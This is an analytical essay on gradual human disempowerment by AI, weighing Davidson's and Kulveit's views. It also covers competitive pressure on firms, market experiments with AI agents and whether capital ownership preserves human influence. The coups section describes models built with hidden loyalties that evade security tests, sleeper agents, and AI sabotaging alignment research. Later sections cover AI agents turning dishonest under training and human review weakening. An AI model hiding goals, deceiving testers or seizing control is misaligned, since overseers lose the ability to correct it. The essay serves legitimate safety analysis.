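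Duvenaud takes the efficiency argument to its extreme by imagining a family living comfortably on an acre of land, long after the machine economy has stopped needing them. The same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings, perhaps more intelligent and more sympathetic than the family, and the rest of society comes to regard the family's way of life as "criminally decadent". Duvenaud wants people to keep enough control to decide how much to give such beings before competition forces an outcome, though he doesn't claim that the beings would have no moral value.

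## The case for putting AI takeover and human power grabs first

Tom Davidson agrees that governments have treated people well partly because they needed them. He told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries gained from having an educated and free population, and that AI seems likely to reverse this. But he sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about misaligned AI and the concentration of power among humans, not as an important danger in its own right. He would work on those two dangers first.

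Davidson made this case in 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he labelled "very rough!" He spent a couple of days reading the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and writing his reactions, and he advised most readers to stop after the summary. Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments, and Davidson conceded a few points.

### Who loses control if alignment works

Davidson finds it easy to believe that even if researchers solve alignment, most people would lose influence as their labour lost its value. Owners, executives and officials could end up with nearly all the power by letting markets and competition run, without anyone plotting to take it.

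Davidson finds it harder to see how the people at the top would also lose control. By his count, a few dozen people run the dominant states, chiefly the United States and China, and the leading AI companies. Like Greenblatt and Shulman, he expects them to ask truthful AI where their policies are leading, and to change course if they are about to lose power. Because they are so few and would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a broken promise. Even if competition stayed fierce, he imagines that a leader could wait in a bunker while AI delegates competed for them, then control whatever the delegates had gained. He also expects owners of capital to stay powerful because their investments would keep earning.

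Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment. Someone who gave each of the first two a 20% chance would give the third 2%.

Davidson's guess isn't based on a model, and it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. If nearly everyone slowly loses influence but a few hundred people stay in charge, he counts that as power concentration. Someone mainly worried about ordinary citizens could therefore accept his number and still think this slow loss of influence is one of the most likely ways for things to go wrong. One of Kulveit's co-authors also objected that Davidson's standard was too demanding, because a danger can deserve attention without being as plausible as a takeover. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

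### Letting aligned AI decide

Kulveit and his co-authors mostly treat the transfer of decisions to AI as the thing to prevent. Davidson thinks it could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in all these respects. Refusing to hand big decisions to such AI could then be a grave mistake, which he compares to leaving them to a ten-year-old. A mayor who let an aligned system run her city's hospitals might get more of what she wanted than if she ran them herself, and so have more control in the sense that matters to Davidson.

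This conflicts with rules that would permanently keep humans in particular roles. But he would drop such rules only after "strong evidence of deep alignment", and the training results of 2026 fall well short of that. He also conceded in the comments that people should perhaps require more of an AI system that governs them than a lack of power-seeking. So he and Kulveit could support many of the same limits in the near term, though they disagree about whether a good future would eventually remove them.

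### The case for waiting

Davidson ranks the faster dangers higher mainly because they require early preparation. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will be working hard to defeat any resistance.

A slow loss of influence gives people more time to respond. They can watch it begin, learn how it works and act with far more knowledge than anyone has today. They can also put powerful AI to work on the problem, as long as the AI isn't sabotaging them. If the process threatened everyone, they would all want to fix it. Davidson concludes that people should leave most of the work on this problem until later.

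### Would partly aligned AI stay that way?

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks when AI is partly aligned, so that it doesn't try to seize power but persistently fails to serve people well. If alignment is much worse, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover, while Davidson thinks people at the top keep control if it is much better. He doubts that partial alignment would last.

His reasoning starts from the amount of research AI could do. People would set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. In five years, each would get through over five centuries of thought. He expects one of two outcomes:

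- The systems are aligned well enough to make real progress. Their successors are then better aligned and do better alignment research, which improves the next generation further.
- The systems are too misaligned to make much progress. They may be sabotaging the research while pretending to help, which is the familiar takeover danger. Or they may only want approval for work that looks good.

Davidson thinks people would probably notice the problem, because systems that only wanted approval would have no reason to stop them from improving oversight. The next attempt at alignment might then produce truly aligned AI, or AI that sought power. He admits that partial alignment might persist, because alignment could get harder as systems become more intelligent and take on more complicated work. Millions of AI researchers might then only keep pace with the growing difficulty.

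In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing known failures, which is some evidence for the first outcome. But the agents had tests to improve against, and a system that optimizes only for approval would do well on those too. A solution could also go unused. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects aligned AI to remain much less capable than the alternative. If so, companies under competitive pressure would keep choosing partly aligned systems no matter how much research anyone did.

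### AI-enabled coups

Davidson's preferred alternative is work on preventing coups. In *AI-enabled coups*, he and his co-authors call the danger comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Advanced AI could help a plotter do without people who might refuse to cooperate, in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him.
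- **Secret loyalty.** The chief executive of an AI company could have its models built to serve him while they appear to serve everyone else. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the models they help design.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military robots.

A short story in the report combines all three. In 2030, the United States puts its most advanced AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. Security tests don't detect it, and the military buys drones and tanks that run on the compromised models. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

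Parts of this scenario have precedents. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, and some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Neither precedent comes close to a hidden loyalty that survives several generations of models and deceives an army's testers.

The proposed defences against human power grabs include audits for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring for suspicious activity, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Nearly all of them would also help against AI takeover. An auditor checking whether a model is secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive may also find a hidden goal of the model's own. This is a good practical argument for Davidson's ranking, since the same work reduces both dangers. The same audits would do little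 about a government that openly and legally lets payments to unemployed citizens shrink.

Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than an AI takeover, but he thinks coups would deserve attention even if they were only a tenth as bad. A commenter objected to the second claim. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future, a human takeover destroys a tenth of it, and a human takeover ends the race that makes an AI takeover likely. The expected value of the future is then 0.9 after a coup and 1 − *p* without one, where *p* is the chance of an AI takeover, so preventing the coup does harm if *p* is above 10%.

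Another participant replied that the coup would give AI a chance to take power. Most people would oppose the plotter, so he couldn't rely on them to supervise his AI and would have to trust it. If the AI keeps the power for itself with probability *q*, the future after a coup is worth only 0.9(1 − *q*). With *p* at 20%, the coup is better only when *q* is below about 11%. Both sides then wanted to check how each proposed defence would affect AI takeover, which favours audits over measures that only move control of AI from one group to another.

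Coups are less neglected than they were. Forethought, the research group Davidson co-founded, reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration as its second most important problem. But Forethought's researchers haven't settled how much of that danger comes from deliberate plots. Rose Hadshar, who worked on the coups report, wrote in *New 80k problem profile* (2025) that she wished people better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she favoured some measures that could help with all three, such as giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

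### Davidson argues the other side

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing scenario he could in which everyone does lose power. It begins with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs developing their own AI, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it pursues projects of its own when it can get away with it. Companies that use it still gain a large advantage over rivals that refuse to.

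People then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. They say they are in no position to judge an AI that wants to spend resources on paperclips. Some come to think that AI ought to inherit the world, a view called successionism. Others stop caring about anything more than twenty years away. People also prefer assistants that play down the danger, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. AI companies notice and invest less in truthfulness. A minority still wants the truth, but its members start fewer AI companies and deploy less AI, so their share of wealth shrinks unless they change their minds.

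The leaders don't stop this because there are now hundreds of them and many despise one another. They also expect to live comfortably, so they have little to lose. Even those who want an agreement can't verify one. One country's AI would have to inspect all the training data and code behind the other's, but the second country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets home, so neither AI can be the first to earn trust. Eventually, a person needs superintelligent AI to compete at all, and that AI directs over 99% of the value to its own ends and returns the rest to its owner.

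Davidson then considered the same story with alignment solved. In this version, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and the companies eventually deceive themselves about the difference. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and that honesty might carry over to other questions. Employees would also want truthful models for their own use. He also thought that radical cultural change often happens because older generations die, and that people might stop dying. One reply was that people usually lose their cultural influence well before death, when they stop working, and that gradual disempowerment would have the same effect on almost everyone.

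The scenario requires many things to go wrong at once, so it is reasonable to give it a low probability. But it also shows how much the tenfold guess depends on the assumption that only a few dozen people would need to agree.

### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit began by distinguishing two meanings of "aligned". Some people call a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks everyone could lose power to such systems. He accepts Davidson's claim if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection. Davidson answered that even with systems of the first kind, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than he is about power-seeking AI, so they disagree about more than the definition.

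On the economy, Kulveit argued that investments and public payments protect people only while the state enforces property rights and keeps paying. Davidson asked why this would make the state more important than it is now, since property already depends on it completely. Another participant replied convincingly that a worker can still earn a wage if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

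Davidson had expected people with money to keep culture friendly to humans through what they chose to buy. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want to buy. In his example, anonymous accounts run by people with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI that produced the culture. This may not help much if the owners compete for attention, as clickbait producers already do.

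Kulveit disagreed most sharply about the state. He thinks leaders mostly serve their institutions, so he doesn't believe a few dozen people are in control. He asked whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as a whole, officials could come to approve decisions they no longer made. If it served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why the officials in the first case wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals.

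Kulveit used the British king to show that formal power can become empty, since the government does many things in his name that he doesn't decide. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate. This history fits Davidson's view better than Kulveit's, because the kings knew what was happening and some fought it.

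Leaders might also see the danger and accept it. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI do what it likes with his domain afterwards. Rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Another participant asked why today's leaders so often appoint bad advisers if they want the truth. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might give enough warning of death or total loss of control, but not of a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

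### Could the process become irreversible first?

Waiting works only if people recognise the problem while they can still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide the loss of influence. They list the location of any tipping points as an open research question, and people can't plan to act just before a tipping point if they don't know where it is. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 warning that near-term choices may commit humanity to a bad outcome that takes a long time to arrive.

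Help from future AI may have a similar problem. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that by the time companies and governments build superintelligent AI, weaker AI will already have spread through them, made people less relevant there, and changed what these institutions reward. A chief executive might still get excellent advice from the new systems, but a teacher who lost her job ten years earlier would have little say in what those systems worked on.

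Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives Davidson some support in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He criticises gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow the decline. He thinks people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness without at least attempting a serious revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions have already bargained and gone on strike over AI.

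But a revolt is a dangerous way to correct course. Jedlička notes that suppressing one could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also points out that some risks become clear only after a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change. Fossil fuels are still hard to give up after decades of warnings.

A simple calculation shows what the case for waiting requires. Suppose an hour of work done later, with AI's help, achieves *k* times as much as an hour today, but there is a probability *r* that the process will have become irreversible by then. Waiting is better when

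*k*(1 − *r*) > 1.

If AI makes later work ten times as productive, waiting is better unless *r* is above 90%. This is a strong argument for postponing much of the research. The argument doesn't apply to work that reduces *r*, such as measuring human influence or passing constitutional protections while people still have the leverage to demand them, because that work is worth little if it comes too late.

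The slow danger may also come before the fast one. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to lose influence gradually until, for instance, much of the military is automated, and then to lose the rest quickly through a coup or some unfamiliar kind of takeover. Kulveit likewise thinks the gradual process makes coups more likely. If they are right, a rule that keeps human soldiers and officials in place long enough to refuse an illegal order would help preserve human influence and prevent coups.

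## How strong competitive pressure is

Christiano and Critch both expect companies that spend money or time on serving people to lose some ground to companies that don't, but they disagree about how much. The amount matters because a loss of a third over several centuries would be easy to tolerate, while a loss of nearly everything within fifteen years would leave little time for treaties or new institutions.

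### What spending on people costs

In 2021, Christiano gave Critch an example in which the average saver reinvests 99% of their income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its members. He said the group's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, a decline he thought was very slow.

It is slower than he said. Assume that everyone earns the same return *r*, so that wealth grows at *r* times the fraction saved. If average saving is *S*, the economy grows over a time *t* by a factor *G* = e^(*rSt*). A group that saves *s* grows by e^(*rst*), which equals *G*^(*s*/*S*). Dividing the group's growth by the economy's gives

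share multiplier = *G*^(*s*/*S* − 1).

With *G* at 10,000, *s* at 0.95 and *S* at 0.99, the multiplier is 0.69, so the group's share falls by 31%. The economy would have to grow by a factor of about 28 million before the group lost half its share.

A group that spends half its income and saves the rest keeps only about 1% of its original share, so Christiano's conclusion holds only if people can live well on a small part of their income. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of world output. A critic replied that living as comfortably as people do today would take more like 100%, though he granted that output would grow.

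That growth matters a lot. Suppose the group spends a fixed amount each year, equal to a fraction *f* of its starting income, and reinvests everything else. Compared with a rival that reinvests everything, its relative wealth is

(1 − *f*) + *f*e^(−*rt*),

which falls towards 1 − *f* and then stays there. If the group spends 1% of its starting income, it eventually loses 1% of its share. If it spends 75%, it keeps only a quarter. But if the race starts after everyone's income has grown tenfold, the same standard of living takes 7.5% of income and the group keeps over 92%. A fixed standard of living is therefore expensive mainly at the beginning, when people are still poor compared with what they will become.

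"Slowly" here is measured by how much the economy grows, not by years. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, but at 30% it takes 35. If AI speeds up growth, the group loses the same share in much less time. A modest tax could still prevent the loss. When the economy grows at 10% a year, the 95% saver's wealth grows at about 9.6%, so a yearly transfer to the saver worth 0.4% of its wealth would keep its share steady.

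The formula also assumes secure property. Christiano thought differences in saving would do the most harm where property isn't secure, for instance in a scramble for resources in space or a war between blocs that save at different rates. A group that keeps 69% of its share may still be too weak to defend what remains.

### Losses that happen once and losses that keep growing

If everyone saves equally but human oversight slows one group's growth by 20%, the group's wealth grows by a factor of *G*^0.8 while everyone else's grows by a factor of *G*. Its share shrinks to *G*^(−0.2) of what it was, or about 0.16 after 10,000-fold growth. If the group instead loses 20% of its wealth once, perhaps while it pauses to fix its AI systems, and then grows as fast as everyone else, it permanently keeps 0.8 of its original share.

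| Disadvantage | Share left after 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% when the average is 99% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Saves 50% when the average is 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Grows 20% more slowly | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Loses 20% once | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loses 5% at every doubling of the economy | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Greenblatt thought this difference explained much of his disagreement with the critic, who seemed to him to expect alignment to take extra resources indefinitely. Greenblatt expected it to take them only once, because AI systems actively trying to keep people in power would also align their successors. If he is wrong and each new generation of AI needs fresh alignment work, losing only 5% to that work each time halves the group's share, as the last row of the table shows.

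In the critic's example, two companies each spend $10,000 a month. Company A spends half on one human employee and half on five automated workers, while Company B buys ten automated workers. If the human does as much as one automated worker, A gets the output of six automated workers, while B gets the output of ten. Investors prefer B, which cuts its prices and buys more automation until A goes bankrupt.

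This handicap is serious for a small company, but whether it shrinks as A grows depends on whether A must keep hiring people. With $1 million a month and still only one human, A would have 996 workers to B's 1,000, a handicap of 0.4%. If A needed one human for every five automated workers, the handicap would stay at 40% however large A grew. Someone who decides what to do with the profits is like the single employee, while someone who must approve every purchase is more like the employees whose number has to grow with the company. The check-in game would count both simply as keeping check-ins.

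Greenblatt wasn't defending the job at company A, only the claim that some humans could stay in charge of companies like B.

Even a one-time disadvantage can be decisive if the winner takes everything. Greenblatt imagined two AI companies, one that wants only its AI systems to hold power and one that wants its humans to. The second company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, it has almost a 50% chance of winning. If not, it spends an extra month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of making its AI safe enough. It then needs a lead of more than a month, which it has a 1/3 chance of having, so its chance of winning with its humans in control is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

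The month matters less if the companies are further apart. If the lead could be up to a year either way, the second company would still win 46% of the time, and most of the remaining danger would come from the safety work failing. Greenblatt regards this as a failure to solve alignment, and doesn't think "gradual disempowerment" describes it well.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Christiano has a more general reason to doubt that ruthless competitors must win. In some games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" applies this idea to the long-term future. Under this assumption, whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources can use an equivalent one to gain about as much. The humans' influence must be flexible enough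 that they can decide later what to do with it.

If an unaligned AI gets rich by building chip factories, people can have an aligned AI build the same factories and keep the profits themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument more precise. In her version, humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans divide into 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI, by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence.

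Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers unsolved alignment the most important, because people can't copy a plan that begins with building a very capable AI if every such AI pursues its own goals. The assumption could also fail because people are fragile. An AI that doesn't need food could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people rely on, although machines have weak points too. A reckless minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority would gain nothing by making the same threat. Still, he thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful starting point.

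Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's alignment proposals, saw a conflict between competing well and deferring to people, because an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that doesn't make them. Christiano answered that the user wouldn't give orders like "start a car company", but something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it".

An AI that copied a rival's strategy would probably keep its user's company competitive, but the user would supervise much less. She could check whether she still controls the company, but not whether its strategy is good. If the rival gained its advantage by cancelling reviews, copying its strategy exactly would mean cancelling them too. People could therefore more plausibly use strategy-stealing to keep their share of wealth than to keep frequent human oversight.

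### How a ruthless subculture could spread

Critch's worry begins with a subculture that cares mainly about growth. Christiano asked why its members would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but still invest to gain influence. Critch answered that those people will often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the subculture or investing in it. More and more of the economy then operates as the subculture does, even if most people's values haven't changed. He added that the subculture's members would have a reason to convince everyone else they were harmless.

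Copying can spread a focus on growth much faster than a difference in growth rates can. To use invented numbers, suppose growth-focused companies own 1% of the economy and grow at 10% a year, while the others grow at 8%. The growth-focused companies would need about 250 years to own half the economy. Now suppose that 5% of the other companies' assets also move to the growth-focused group each year, because their owners copy it or buy into it. The group would then own half in about 12 years. If both groups grew at the same rate, it would take about 13.

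So Christiano can be right that a small advantage in growth works very slowly, and Critch can still be right that the economy changes quickly. It depends on how many owners switch. Christiano wanted to know why they would, since the subculture has to be better at gaining influence before anyone has a reason to copy it. He accepted that it would have an advantage from that point on. Owners who buy shares in a ruthless company also gain from its growth, provided that it keeps paying them. (Whether such ownership lasts is a question for the next section.)

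Critch's argument is most worrying where owners copy a successful method and get a side effect they didn't want, and researchers can test whether this happens.

### AI models in competition

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic problems. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions. No agent knew how the market worked or received any feedback, so none could plan to exploit the market.

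One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. The other paid for right and wrong answers alike and charged for each token, a small unit of text that a model produces. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The instructions that survived there included "Silence is mandatory". In a third group, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount.

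This is a small, clear example of a robust agent-agnostic process. It also shows that the same kind of selection can make a service much better when customers pay for the right thing. But the pressure was extreme. In the second market, a typical agent initially spent about 309 units per question and earned 100, so it would have been bankrupt by the fifth question. Few real companies face that much pressure, and customers rarely pay for answers they never check.

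Training can have similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of a message, and the model learned from the winner. They then measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, including false product claims and disinformation. These behaviours increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

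Relative percentages make the increases sound larger than they were. With one training method, Llama won about 56% of sales contests against the version without that training, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the tenth case, Llama became more engaging on social media while spreading less disinformation.

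Dishonesty didn't always help a model win, either. One version of Qwen misrepresented products in 1.4% of its pitches, up from 0.9%, yet won only 50.1% of its sales contests. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to win can make it less honest, but much weaker evidence that an honest competitor must lose, because El and Zou didn't train an honest model equally hard and compare the two.

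*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) came closer to measuring what dishonesty earns. Models haggled over goods such as rice and soap, and sometimes one side was told the other's price limit. The informed side was usually misleading but got the worse deal. As an informed seller, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 29% of the possible gains from trade. The less informed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side gave way.

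Training for profit changed this. A trained seller raised the price by 35 to 47% of the available gains, depending on the training method, and became less honest. With one method, the average buyer paid more than the item was worth to it. But when a single model learned to play both roles against itself, it bargained harder in each role and closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains. This is fairly close to what Critch fears, although the agents met only once and had no reputation to protect.

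*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested AI sellers under rising platform fees, heavy debt and a price war. A reputation system combined with a warrant mechanism, which gave honest sellers a cost advantage, kept deception near zero under the rising fees and heavy debt. The price war partly undermined this safeguard by reducing profit margins and narrowing the cost advantage. A safeguard that works in tests with mild competition may therefore fail when competition is intense.

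### Human review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of changes. The share of changes that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The human check weakened without anyone abolishing it, because each reviewer had about twice as many changes to look at.

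People were still reviewing more changes than before. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, so the number that a person reviewed grew about 2.4-fold. Restoring the old coverage would have taken roughly 31% more human reviews. That is a lot of extra work, but not obviously too much for a company that had just doubled its output. The work also grows with output, as it does for an employee who must approve every purchase.

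The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the company may have given up little of value. But reversals are a crude measure, and He and colleagues warn that counting them misses some defects and long-term maintenance problems. The pressure also came from an internal target, not directly from a rival, and the company was unusually keen on AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar tendency in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% before AI agents were in use, so automation can't explain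 all of the difference, but AI seems to have weakened review most where it was already weak.

### A company that accepted a lower score

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, and first removed cybersecurity material from the training data. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

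Moonshot, a company in a fierce race, gave up some of its model's hacking ability for safety. But few ordinary customers pay for that ability, and Moonshot said it had preserved the model's general programming skill. According to InternetUA, the company also said the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. If so, Moonshot had slowed its progress on hacking without reversing it.

The decision may not have been purely voluntary either. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot still presented the model as a rival to the top American ones on coding. If that claim is right, Moonshot made the model somewhat safer without becoming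 much less competitive. We can learn little from this case about safety measures that would make a model worse at the work its customers want.

### Child labour and ship registration

American factories once competed by employing children. The 1900 census counted about 1.75 million working children aged 10 to 15, nearly one in five. States that wanted to restrict the practice feared losing cotton mills to states with looser laws. Congress tried to remove those states' advantage in 1916 by barring goods made with child labour from interstate trade, but the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. The Court upheld a similar ban passed in 1938. The ban worked because a mill that moved to a more permissive state still needed to sell its cloth in the others.

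By then, there was also less child labor left for the law to end. State laws, schooling and changes in technology had helped bring the share of children in work below 5% by 1930. Some employers had stopped using children despite competition before the federal government stepped in, but a national rule stopped the rest from undercutting everyone else.

A ship is subject to the labour and safety rules of the country where its owner registers it. From the 1920s, American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry to escape stricter rules at home, and other countries set up registries to compete for the business. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between a ship and its country of registration but didn't define one. A 1986 treaty meant to define it never came into force. Owners now register over 70% of the world's shipping tonnage outside their own country.

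Governments have had more success inspecting ships at their own ports. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they flew. An owner can change a ship's registration with some paperwork, but the ship still has to dock in Rotterdam if its cargo is going there.

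## Whether people keep influence once their labour is not needed

The calculations about rival groups of savers assumed that people still own assets after machines take over the work. If they do, they may not need jobs to keep their influence, and protecting human labour is worth much less than Kulveit and colleagues think. Some families already live entirely on dividends and are not considered powerless.

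### The argument from ownership

The optimistic argument has five steps:

1. AI does nearly all the work, and wages fall towards zero.
2. The income that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the companies, machines and land.
3. The owners are people, because AI systems are property and can't own anything themselves.
4. Governments tax this income and pay some of it to people who own little.
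5. People therefore have at least as much to spend as before, and companies still have to make what people want.

There would be enough money to support everyone. The US economy produces about $33 trillion a year, and the country has roughly 340 million people. An extra 20% tax on all income, divided equally, would give each person over $19,000 a year, even without growth. If the economy were ten times larger, a 2% tax would raise the same amount.

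Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Drago, accepts this part of the argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He doesn't think the danger is material poverty if AI is powerful enough. He estimates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before giving 1% of it to foreigners could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months, but about 375 years at 3% growth.

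The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that once AI can found companies and give everyone equally good investment advice, all capital should earn about the same return. The distribution of wealth would then stay roughly as it was when AI took over.

That is good news mainly for people who are already rich. Someone with $50,000 in savings earns $2,500 a year at a 5% return, and would need $1 million to replace a wage of $50,000. Even at 20% she would need $250,000, and she could no longer earn it by working or starting a business. Inequality might also grow sharply just before the change, as shares in AI companies soar. Most people would therefore depend much more on the tax in step 4 than on anything they own.

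Step 5 is also weaker than it looks. If owners reinvest 90% of all income, only a tenth of what the economy makes goes to people's consumption. The rest is chips, power stations and robots that companies build for one another. Investors can still direct that production if they understand and control their companies, but people living on a state income have no say in it as customers.

### What happened to the landowners

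Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held nearly all the capital in most societies and ran their politics. Within 100 to 200 years, the landowners had become minor players or worse, even though factories and railways required enormous investment, which should have strengthened people with capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that humans living off an AI economy could lose their influence in the same way, even if they start out owning everything and the transition is peaceful.

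One reason is that the most valuable kinds of capital change. Landowners knew about land, but the highest returns came from factories, and industrialists who started with much less soon overtook the landowners. Millidge doubts that an investor today can avoid this by buying a small piece of everything, because a share index mostly covers large companies that already exist. Much of the growth in a boom comes from new firms, and some of those need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

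Owners also find it hard to charge for something they don't understand. A landlord knows roughly what a field yields, so he can set a rent that takes nearly all of a farmer's surplus. He has much less idea what a factory on the same field would earn. For example, if the factory would make 1,000 a year, the landlord might be happy with a rent of 200, which leaves the industrialist 800 to build the next factory. Millidge expects humans to undercharge independent AI agents in the same way, which would let the agents gradually build up capital of their own.

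He says that keeping ownership of a growing economy is essentially mathematically impossible unless the existing owners capture all the new value. This is right in the very long run, but the size of the leak matters a great deal. Suppose humans start with all the capital, everyone reinvests everything, and a fraction *m* of the return on human capital goes to AI agents that keep it. When the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the human share is

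*G*^(−*m*).

| Fraction that leaks to AI | Human share after 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today, which would put humans in the bottom row. But the rest now goes to other people. When a landowner lost out to an industrialist, humanity as a whole lost nothing. Humans lose as a group only if AI systems keep their gains, so the outcome depends heavily on whether AI systems can own property and want to.

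A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* expected people to keep most of the capital if they can build aligned AI that is as capable as any other kind and nobody resorts to violence. It would be as if landowners with 60% of the capital had also had 60% of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. This is a good reply about humans in general, but it offers less to a person with modest savings, because whatever she fails to capture goes to a richer person instead of a machine.

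Millidge's remedy is to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He thinks companies have little reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term aims, because obedient AI is just as useful to them. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an employee who can work towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can manage only short tasks. Both could be right if companies can build AI that works on long projects without acquiring aims of its own.

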